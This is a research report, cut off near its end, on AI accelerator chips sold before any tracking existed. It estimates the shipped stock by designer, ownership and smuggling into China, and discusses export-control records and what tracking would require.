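# AI chips sold before tracking existed: how many there are, whether they can be tracked now, and what they mean for enforcement

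## What makes an AI chip untracked?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train and run AI models, which requires doing enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Leading examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The H100, Nvidia's flagship Hopper chip, had a release price of $34,000 in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public data on AI hardware. The largest AI projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, installed in data centers.

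An AI chip is untracked when no regulator or manufacturer can currently verify which chip it is and roughly where it is, even if its owner knows. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and millions of those are untracked. Their makers sold them without any arrangement for checking on them later, so a rule that required tracking from some cut-off date would initially cover none of them.

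### From designer to data center

A handful of companies design AI chips, chiefly Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all of the world's supply and joins each processor to fast memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron. Huawei, whose access to TSMC the United States has restricted, relies on a separate manufacturing chain. A chip is easy to find at this stage because it is in one of a few plants and is due to go to a single designer.

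*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the sales channels for Nvidia's chips. Some end customers buy from Nvidia directly. Others buy complete machines from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, and others buy through distributors and resellers. The few big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with end customers. They supply resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world. On the longest route, a chip changes hands four times before anyone switches it on.

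Nvidia tends to know less about where a chip is each time it is sold. It knows which server maker took a batch of chips, and on a large order it may also know the final buyer. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, report that large orders often involve a three-way negotiation between the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia. On a small order, Nvidia may know only the distributor, while the distributor knows the reseller and only the reseller has dealt with the customer. The customer can then resell the machine.

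Designers can more easily track chips they keep for themselves. Google, for example, has installed most of its TPUs in its own data centers, so it knows which buildings they are in. This is becoming less true. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of shipments, Google's TPU customers in 2026 include outside companies such as Anthropic.

### Ordinary goods until October 2022

For most of their history, AI chips were ordinary commercial goods that a designer could sell to almost anyone, with little legal reason to ask where they went afterwards. The earliest US controls on computing hardware for China covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies. The United States did not broadly restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China until October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and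 partly loosened them later that year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces these controls. They are meant to keep China and other rivals from developing and deploying advanced AI, and to preserve an American lead in the most powerful chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes the US interest in that lead as both geopolitical and technological. BIS has few staff for this work, so it leaves most of the screening of buyers to exporters. In mid-2025, Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

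Grunewald and Fist point out that AI chip companies mostly lack defense firms' long experience with sensitive exports. They also find that because exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, a company that does the minimum due diligence is legally safer than one that investigates further. Under BIS guidance, however, a "red flag" in a transaction creates a duty to inquire, and an exporter may not deliberately avoid information. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), exporters must already trace end users down the supply chain, but enforcement gaps remain, and closing them would take stricter checks on intermediaries.

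No one had a commercial reason to build tracking into the hardware either. Erik Wood, a security director at the chipmaker Infineon, told Semiconductor Engineering for *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that he had calculated in 2020 that embedded location tracking would raise the price of a microcontroller, a small processor found in appliances, from $2 to $5. Infineon settled for a cryptographic proof of origin instead. A few extra dollars would barely affect the price of a $34,000 AI accelerator, so for AI chips the likelier explanation is that neither customers nor governments were asking for tracking. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022 and must have settled most of its design before the rule existed.

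The 2022 export controls changed where sellers could send chips but did not change the chips themselves. An H100 that a permitted buyer received in 2024 is no easier to find than an older model sold in 2020. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the subject from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, regulators had no reliable way to track where exported chips ended up being used.

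### Identity, location and ownership

People who call for "tracking" may mean that each chip should have a unique identity, a verified location, or an owner listed in a registry. A chip can have one of these without the others.

A unique identity lets an inspector tell one H100 from another. The simplest version is a serial number, which anyone can copy onto a label. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro, alleging that they conspired to smuggle servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for the missing machines during an inspection. A stronger version of identity uses a secret key stored inside the chip. A working chip can use this key to prove its identity, a process called attestation.

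A verified location is evidence of roughly where a chip is that does not depend on the holder's word. An inspector can provide it for the day they visit the data center. A delay-based location check could provide it repeatedly and remotely by timing how long the chip's signed reply takes to reach a trusted server.

No registry links each AI chip to its owner and intended location. Avellar and Grunewald propose one, run by BIS and organized by serial number. Grunewald and Fist had earlier suggested a lighter requirement, under which anyone transferring more than 100 controlled chips in a deal with a foreign party or location would have to notify BIS within a month. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several changes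 of owner.

In this report, tracking means that someone other than the holder can verify both which chip it is and roughly where it is. If a check verified location but not identity, a holder could use one chip that is where it should be to pass the check for a hundred missing ones. Enforcement also requires a registry, because evidence that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur is useful only if someone has recorded that it was supposed to be in Tokyo. Without any checks, the registry is just a list of owners' declarations.

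### The records that already exist

Every AI chip leaves records behind. The manufacturer assigns a serial number, sellers issue invoices, and carriers keep shipping documents. If the chip leaves from a US port, the exporter normally files an electronic declaration with the government. This filing is the most important official record because, as BIS's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities* explains, the Census Bureau uses it for trade statistics and BIS uses it for export control.

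An export declaration describes a shipment and was not designed to track the chips in it. eCFR's *Electronic Export Information data elements*, the current text of the filing rules, requires the exporter to give the recipient abroad, the country of destination, the description, quantity and value of the goods, and a reference number for the shipment, but no serial numbers. When the foreign buyer is a reseller and the exporter does not know the end user, the exporter reports the reseller as the "ultimate consignee." The destination is the one known at the time of export, so a truthful and complete declaration can be out of date within a week. The rules call for special care before naming places such as Singapore, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates or the Netherlands as the final destination, because goods from the United States often pass through them on the way to somewhere else.

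Many chips never pass through a US port. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers behind the CSET report, told Tavenner that US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but have them made elsewhere, which makes diversion harder for US law enforcement to detect. US export law still applies to those chips, but a server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia generates no filing at a US port.

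BIS also has license applications, which name end users and quantities. Avellar and Grunewald note that these applications, like the filings, record cumulative shipments and cannot show what is on a site today. The general recordkeeping rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs. Operators of a small class of data centers that BIS has approved in advance are the exception, and they must keep these logs and report twice a year.

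A chip's owner has the best record of where it is. Data center operators need an asset list to run their facilities, often detailed down to the individual rack. A regulator has to request that list, then either trust it or send someone to check it against the machines. Support and warranty accounts are less reliable. They can link a serial number to whoever requests a repair, but a holder who wants to avoid detection can choose not to request one. Nvidia is developing software that estimates a chip's location, but it is opt-in.

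Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate how computing capacity is divided between countries, but a national total cannot be used to locate a particular server. Investigators can track a few shipments more closely. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), citing Reuters, reported that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in servers they thought likely to be diverted. These devices help investigators build cases against smugglers, but they don't track chips in shipments that nobody suspected.

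### Three chips, three degrees of obscurity

Someone usually knows where an AI chip is, but chips differ in who knows and in whether an outsider could confirm it. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Dorsey (2026) writes of the most advanced semiconductors that "we have no idea where they go," which is an overstatement for a large part of the stock.

An H100 in a large US cloud company's own data center is untracked, even though the company can say which rack it is in. BIS has no way to check its location remotely, and a chip that stays in the United States need not appear in any export filing. Outsiders can estimate how many such chips the company owns, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) does this for the largest US cloud firms. An inspector with the right to enter would very probably find the chip where the company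 said it was. Bringing it into a tracking system would mostly mean getting a cooperative owner to share information it already has and adding a technical check.

The same model of chip might instead be in a server that a distributor sold to a reseller in Southeast Asia, which sold it to a local firm. The exporter may know only about the reseller. The reseller has an invoice naming the local firm, but if that firm has since moved or sold the server, the invoice won't show where it is now. BIS can pursue foreign resellers who break US rules, but Avellar and Grunewald judge that following a chip through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation from their governments, because it would require access to company records and perhaps inspections abroad. The chip may well be where it should be, but US officials can't tell it apart from one that isn't.

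The third chip has been smuggled, and its paperwork is deliberately false. Grunewald and Fist recount a case that the news site The Information uncovered. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data center to hold the chips temporarily in case Nvidia's staff inspected them. Some weeks later the chips went to China, though the sales records placed them in Malaysia.

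Smugglers can hide their activity in other places besides data center space. In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas divides the smuggling route into initial procurement, evasion of customs, exit from the port and transshipment through other countries, and identifies 11 possible tactics, which smugglers can combine to make detection harder. The eventual holder knows where the chip is but has strong reasons not to declare it, update it or let it respond to a server's query. Smuggled chips are a minority of the stock, but the estimates Tavenner cites put them in the hundreds of thousands, and smuggling is what the controls exist to prevent.

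### Counting chips and counting capacity

A count of untracked chips can mislead because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore often convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by an H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Older chips count for less. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* converts 147,645 of Nvidia's earlier A100 chips to 46,554 H100e.

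US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 8,000. If it performs half as many 16-bit operations per second, its TPP at 16 bits is also 8,000. Chips usually slow down in about this proportion, so the choice between the two measures rarely changes a comparison much, according to Epoch AI. By either measure, a TPUv7 counts for about 2.3 H100s.

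Both measures are based on specifications, and real performance can be lower. Neither measure counts physical devices, which are what an inspector has to find. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of computing capacity were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, but the number of chips this represents depends on the mix of models. A registry would need one entry for each chip, regardless of its speed.

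## How many AI chips have already been shipped?

The largest designers had delivered about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100e. The two numbers match because weaker old chips and more powerful new ones happened to average about one H100 each. If growth continued at its recent rate, the stock reached roughly 42 million H100e, or about 30 million chips, by the end of September 2026.

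These figures are estimates, because most designers do not publish how many chips they sell. For many chip models, the highest plausible figure is about twice the lowest.

### The stock by designer

The most detailed public source is Epoch AI's chip sales database, which launched on January 8, 2026. At launch, the group's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total capacity at more than 15 million H100e, with Nvidia figures running only to October 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, updated later in 2026, gives a total of about 20 million H100e through the end of 2025.

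The table below breaks that total down by designer. It combines Epoch AI's quarterly estimates through September 2025 with fourth-quarter figures from Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart that uses the same unit. It also includes a later correction for Amazon. Fourth-quarter chip counts are less exact because they are inferred from capacity.

| Designer | Chips delivered by end of 2025 | Capacity (H100e) | Share of capacity |
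|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 10.3 million | 13.6 million | 67% |
| Google | about 6 million | 3.8 million | 18% |
| AMD | about 0.9 million | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Amazon | 1.6 to 2.4 million | 1.0 to 1.1 million | 5% |
| Huawei | about 1.25 million | 0.7 million | 3% |

Nvidia and Google together account for about 85% of the capacity and around 80% of the chips. Whether the existing stock can be tracked therefore depends mostly on what these two companies can do with chips they have already delivered. Google has a larger share of the chips than of the capacity because many of its TPUs are small, cheap chips designed for inference (running trained AI models).

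### From revenue to a number of chips

One way to count AI chips is to look for the computing clusters that contain them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a dataset of known clusters, but estimated that it captured only 10–20% of existing capacity by comparing its total with production and sales figures, which also cover unannounced clusters.

Epoch AI uses sales to estimate how many chips have been shipped. For Nvidia, it takes the quarterly revenue the company reports from data center computing products and subtracts 1–5% for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls, and then divides each model's revenue by an average price drawn from press reports and analysts. Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range, so its estimate of the number of chips is also a range.

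The quarter that ended on January 26, 2025 is a good example because Nvidia disclosed that it earned $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips. The main model was the B200, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Analysts priced a rack of 72 at $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but that includes networking and other equipment. Epoch AI settled on a range of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip.

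The quarter's $11 billion in Blackwell sales works out to about 262,000 chips at $42,000 each, or about 333,000 at $33,000. A middle price of about $37,000 gives 295,000. Each B200 performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the total is roughly 750,000 H100e, with a range of 660,000 to 840,000.

Nvidia's financial quarters don't line up with the calendar, so only about 71% of this quarter fell in 2024. 71% of 295,000 is about 210,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate for the last three months of 2024 is 201,000 B200s, with a 90% confidence interval of 172,000 to 235,000. The deduction for software and cloud revenue can explain most of the difference.

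Huang later gave shipment figures that can be used to check the method. He said that through October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell "GPUs", excluding sales to China. He counted each Blackwell package as two GPUs because it contains two pieces of silicon, so the Blackwell figure equals 3 million chips as they are usually counted. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers, which is close, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is about 15% too low. Nvidia's Blackwell figure is at or just above the upper end of the model's confidence intervals. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices too high.

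The other designers disclose less, so Epoch AI uses a different method for each:

- **Google** buys its TPUs from Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in AI chip revenue for its 2024 financial year, of which 65–70% came from custom accelerators. Subtracting about $1 billion for Meta, the other main customer, leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU from its manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. The TPU v6e, for example, costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make and sells to Google for about $4,100.
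- **AMD** said that its Instinct AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI spreads this over the year and divides by estimated prices, such as $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X.
- **Amazon** said in February 2026 that it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, which could mean that they were delivered or that they were already running.
- **Huawei**'s figures come from outside analysts, who disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave only 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI uses 800,000.

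### How large the errors are

Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times it. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, where the intervals are much narrower, and least confident about Amazon.

Past corrections show that the intervals are not too wide. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated, mainly from the size of two large data centers, that Amazon had shipped about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and said it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million. Amazon then disclosed a figure of 1.4 million, which meant the estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8, and Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure in March.

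Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that revised assumptions about when Google switched from one TPU model to the next raised the estimate of total TPU computing capacity by 36%, but the estimated number of chips by only 5%. Google's total spending constrains the number of chips fairly well, but capacity depends much more on which models Google bought, and it publishes little about that.

Amazon's correction removed about 0.7 million H100e from a stock of about 20 million, so errors of this size change the total only slightly. They are a bigger problem for a regulator checking whether a particular company has declared all its chips, because an apparent shortfall of several hundred thousand could be a mistake in the estimate.

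### Hopper leads in chips, Blackwell in capacity

Through about October 2025, Nvidia had sold more than twice as many Hopper chips as Blackwell chips, but the Blackwells had more computing capacity. The table shows the main generations, using the same Epoch AI data and the corrected Trainium2 figure. The Amazon and Huawei figures run to the end of 2025.

| Generation | Chips | Capacity (H100e) | H100e per chip |
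|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere (A100, A800) | 1.0 million | 0.3 million | 0.3 |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200, H800) | 4.4 million | 4.4 million | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H20 (Hopper, reduced for China) | 1.5 million | 0.2 million | 0.15 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | 2.5 million | 6.4 million | 2.5 |
| Google TPU v5e and v5p | 3.0 million | 0.8 million | 0.3 |
| Google TPU v6e | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 0.9 |
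| Google TPU v7 | 0.1 million | 0.2 million | 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4 million | 0.9 million | 0.7 |
| AMD MI300 series | 0.7 million | 0.9 million | 1.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.6 million | 0.2 million | 0.35 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.65 million | 0.5 million | 0.8 |

The order changes because performance per chip varies widely. One Blackwell has the capacity of about 17 H20s. A tracking program that covered every Blackwell and no other Nvidia chip would reach 27% of the company's chips but 56% of their total capacity.

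Recent TPU shipments show the same effect within a single product line. Somala and You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a capacity of 2 million H100e. That was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, and double the capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 780,000 TPUs in the same quarter a year earlier, with a capacity of 0.8 million H100e. Broadcom, which by 2026 was supplying Anthropic as well as Google, therefore shipped almost the same number of TPUs in both quarters, but with about 2.5 times the capacity in the second.

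Older chips' share of the stock also depends on how capacity is measured. H100e are based on arithmetic speed, but inference also depends on memory and on how quickly chips can exchange data. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that accounts for these to measure capacity for running AI agents. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. By this index, older chips make up an even smaller share of the stock than the table suggests.

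### Growth and the share sold in the past year

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Juniewicz and You, gives a lower rate of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 3.3-fold figure includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT.

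The growth rate determines how much of the stock is new. When sales grow steadily for several years, the stock grows at about the same rate. If the stock grows by a factor of *g* in a year, the chips that existed a year ago make up 1/*g* of today's capacity, and those sold since then make up 1 − 1/*g*. About 70% of capacity is therefore less than a year old if growth is 3.3-fold, and 60% if it is 2.5-fold.

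The estimates for 2025 fall between the two. Designers delivered about 13.7 million H100e that year, or 67% of the year-end stock. The share is lower when counted in chips. Nvidia's sales in the twelve months to September 2025 made up about 68% of the capacity it had delivered since 2022, but only 49% of the chips.

At the same growth rate, the total would have reached about 42 million H100e by the end of September 2026. Designers added about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and growth of 2.5-fold a year, or about 26% a quarter, would have added 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million in the next three quarters. Applying Li's figure of 2.6-fold growth to the 16 million H100e that existed in September 2025 gives nearly the same total, although both calculations rely on Epoch AI's sales data. If the new chips averaged a little over 2 H100e each, designers delivered about 10 million of them in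 the first nine months of 2026, which brings the number of chips to about 30 million.

The true total could be somewhat lower. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had recorded no Rubin revenue by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

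### Chips outside the count

Epoch AI covers the largest chip designers and estimates that the others together account for less than 10% of global capacity. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most were probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's capacity. Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova also make AI chips. Epoch AI has since added Cambricon, a Chinese designer that sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, each with roughly a quarter of an H100's capacity.

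The database also goes back only to 2022 for Nvidia and Google and to 2024 for most others, so it excludes early A100s and all earlier chips. Amazon's newest chip, Trainium3, was missing as of February 2026 for lack of evidence. These gaps affect the number of chips more than their total computing capacity, since old chips are weak and Trainium3 had only just gone on sale.

It is less clear whether gaming cards should count as AI chips. People use them for small-scale AI work, but Epoch AI leaves them out because they are much less suitable for large projects. Close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years has come from data center products, but a gaming card costs far less than an AI chip, so even a small share of revenue represents many cards. A tracking rule that included them could cover far more devices but comparatively little additional capacity for advanced AI.

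Epoch AI tries to count chips that have been delivered, some of which are not yet in use. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much computing is happening today, but it suits the question of tracking, because chips in a warehouse are also untracked and are easier to move than those in a data center. The count includes chips that have failed or been retired, though Epoch AI expects these to have only a small effect on total capacity.

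### Comparison with other estimates

*Narrative* (2026), by the semiconductor research firm TechInsights, values the market for AI processors and accelerator cards at $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for the same quarter add up to about $51 billion, or $50 billion with the Trainium2 correction. TechInsights uses a broader definition that includes CPUs for AI, which probably explains much of the gap. Small designers may account for some of the rest. Epoch AI also values TPUs and Trainium chips at what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers. If TechInsights values them higher, the gap would be wider even if both counted the same number of chips.

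The analyst firm Fubon Research counts chips directly and estimates that Nvidia supplied 8.2 million data center AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*. Extending Epoch AI's growth rate through December gives about 33 million H100e for all designers that year. If Nvidia kept its two-thirds share and its chips still averaged 2.5 H100e, it would sell about 8.7 million chips, only 6% more than Fubon's figure. Nvidia's more powerful Rubin chips could account for the difference, since fewer of them would provide the same capacity.

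Broadcom's revenue offers a rougher check on the TPU figure. TIKR's *Google, Anthropic and OpenAI Just Locked In Broadcom's Q3 Earnings Through 2028* reports that the company earned $16.7 billion from AI chips in its third financial quarter of 2026, 73% of it (about $12.2 billion) from custom accelerators. At Epoch AI's estimate of $12,000 per TPU v7, 800,000 TPUs would cost $9.6 billion, leaving about a fifth of that $12.2 billion for other custom accelerators. HSBC had forecast a similar split for 2026, with Google accounting for 78%. This check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI also derives its TPU estimates from Broadcom's revenue.

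## Who holds the shipped chips, and where are they?

Seven American companies own more than three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, and each knows which buildings its chips are in. The rest is harder to account for because it is split between smaller holders, which nobody has fully listed, and people who acquired chips in breach of US export rules and want to hide them. The best ownership estimates stop at the end of 2025, so the shares below are for that date unless otherwise stated.

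### The largest owners

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the capacity delivered by the main chip designers, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The industry calls these companies hyperscalers because of the size of their data center fleets. Google has the most capacity, about 5 million H100e. That is a quarter of the world total, and most of it is in Google's own TPUs.

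The other two companies are CoreWeave and xAI. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It had about 520,000 Nvidia chips, equal to roughly 850,000 H100e, or 4% of the total. xAI, an AI developer that is now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100e, or 3%.

Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign to an owner. Nvidia's are harder because the company does not publish a customer list, though it does say that the biggest cloud companies bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' figures, such as an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000. It then checks the result against each company's capital spending and allows for the 5–10% discount that large buyers get. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21%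 of Nvidia's data center sales in 2025, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%.

CoreWeave's figure is better supported. The company disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. For 2025 it published only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI converts the added megawatts into chips using the power that servers for each chip model need.

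Epoch AI estimates what smaller owners hold, its "Other" category, by subtracting large owners' chips from the total, so an error about a large owner also changes that estimate. In April 2026 it found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, which had inflated "Other" by around 1 million H100e, about 5% of the world total.

Outsiders know less about where these companies keep their chips than about how many they own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not assign chips to countries, and hyperscalers often build data centers abroad. Epoch's separate map of large AI data centers covers less than half of the world's capacity. But some sites are well documented. Nearly all of xAI's chips are in two data centers in the Memphis area, and by September 2025 a single campus in Abilene, Texas, held around half the Nvidia capacity that Oracle had bought that year.

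Companies often use AI chips that they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). To find the chips that trained a particular model, a regulator would usually have to ask the cloud company rather than the developer.

Ownership may not keep getting more concentrated. Nvidia said its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026 came mainly from customers outside the top five. Google's TPU sales to Anthropic also spread ownership more widely.

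### Smaller clouds, governments and universities

About 14% of the world's capacity, or roughly 2.8 million H100e, belongs to owners other than the seven large ones and the Chinese holders described below. There are at least dozens of neoclouds, and Epoch AI thinks they may own most of this remainder. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that also holds for computing capacity, those 15 together have less than 0.85 million H100e. About 2 million then belongs to still smaller clouds, clouds in other regions, and companies that use their own chips, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for AI training in September 2025.

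National projects overlap with this group. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data center revenue to "sovereign AI", a marketing term for projects meant to give a country outside the United States its own AI capacity. It said most of these customers were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Governments promote the projects, but companies usually own the chips, so a government that wanted to declare the chips in its country would often need records from a private operator.

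Epoch AI gives no separate figure for chips that governments or universities own. Both probably own few chips compared with the cloud companies, but they could still make up many of the entries in a registry.

### Chips on their way to a buyer

Epoch AI counts a chip as sold when the designer records the revenue, which for Nvidia is often when the chip reaches a server maker. Assembly, shipping and installation can then take weeks or months. At the delivery rate of late 2025, each month of average delay would leave about 1.5 million H100e, or 7% of the stock, between the chip designer and a working data center.

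Most of these chips are probably on their way to large cloud companies. Even CoreWeave, which tries to time its purchases closely, had an estimated 79,000 chips waiting for power at the end of 2025. No public source shows how many are with distributors and resellers. The total excludes Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, because Nvidia had not yet sold it.

Nvidia's accounts don't help to locate the chips, because for years the company reported revenue by the customer's billing address. According to its annual report for the financial year that ended in January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18% of revenue, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%, or at most $2.6 billion. Customers used Singapore to centralize their invoicing, and Nvidia almost always shipped the products elsewhere.

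At least $21 billion of the goods billed to Singapore therefore went to other countries, which the report did not list. The billing figure does not show that Singapore holds a large share of Nvidia's chips, nor is it evidence that the chips went on to China. A shipping address would be more useful, but it may only be that of the factory that builds the servers.

### Estimates of smuggling into China

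Nobody has counted smuggled chips directly, so researchers start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered and estimate how many chips those cases missed. Gregory Allen told the House science committee in written testimony that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia chip smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources described large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024. The main estimates therefore begin in 2024.

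Grunewald and Fist made the first estimate, in a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). They estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10% of the computing capacity for AI training that China acquired that year, though the full range is 1% to 40%.

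Their method multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each sells in a year. The inputs come from news investigations. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, and one seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Epoch AI, which reused the method, gives ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which multiply to 120,000, close to the published median. Sales per seller are the less certain input, since the highest figure is almost 60 times the lowest.

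Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers brought 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025 combined, with a 90% confidence interval of 211,000 to 1.1 million. This is probably the source of the "over 450,000" chips that Tavenner credits only to "one estimate". A similar figure of 452,000, by the ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria, is in H100 equivalents; his estimate in chips was 378,000. Epoch AI's total in H100 equivalents is 660,000, higher than its chip count because it assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

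Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. The first follows chips as they leave the legal supply chain:

1. **Add up the known cases.** Public allegations through 2025 cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up 89% of that capacity.
2. **Discount them.** Many of the allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case, and allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.
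3. **Scale up for undetected smuggling.** Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of the total, with a range of 10% to 80%.

Suppose, for illustration, that 130,000 of the 282,000 H100e reached China. If 25% of smuggling is detected, the true total would be 520,000, close to Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this method. A 10% detection rate would put the total at 1.3 million, and an 80% rate at about 160,000. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's assumed rate draws on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which may be poor guides to chip smuggling, where two cases account for most of the known activity.

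The second method is a version of Grunewald and Fist's calculation for sellers inside China. Epoch AI extends it to 2025 and raises the result to cover chips that buyers import without going through a gray-market seller, which gives a median of 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI then combines the two results, giving more weight to the first. The two results roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but the methods are not independent because both draw on some of the same news investigations.

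Customs data provide a separate check. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Some of the gap could come from ordinary servers or from differences in how the two countries classify goods. If most of the gap is smuggling, this one route would account for about a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

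### Three routes that C4ADS documented

Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a September report for C4ADS, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify three ways in which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China:

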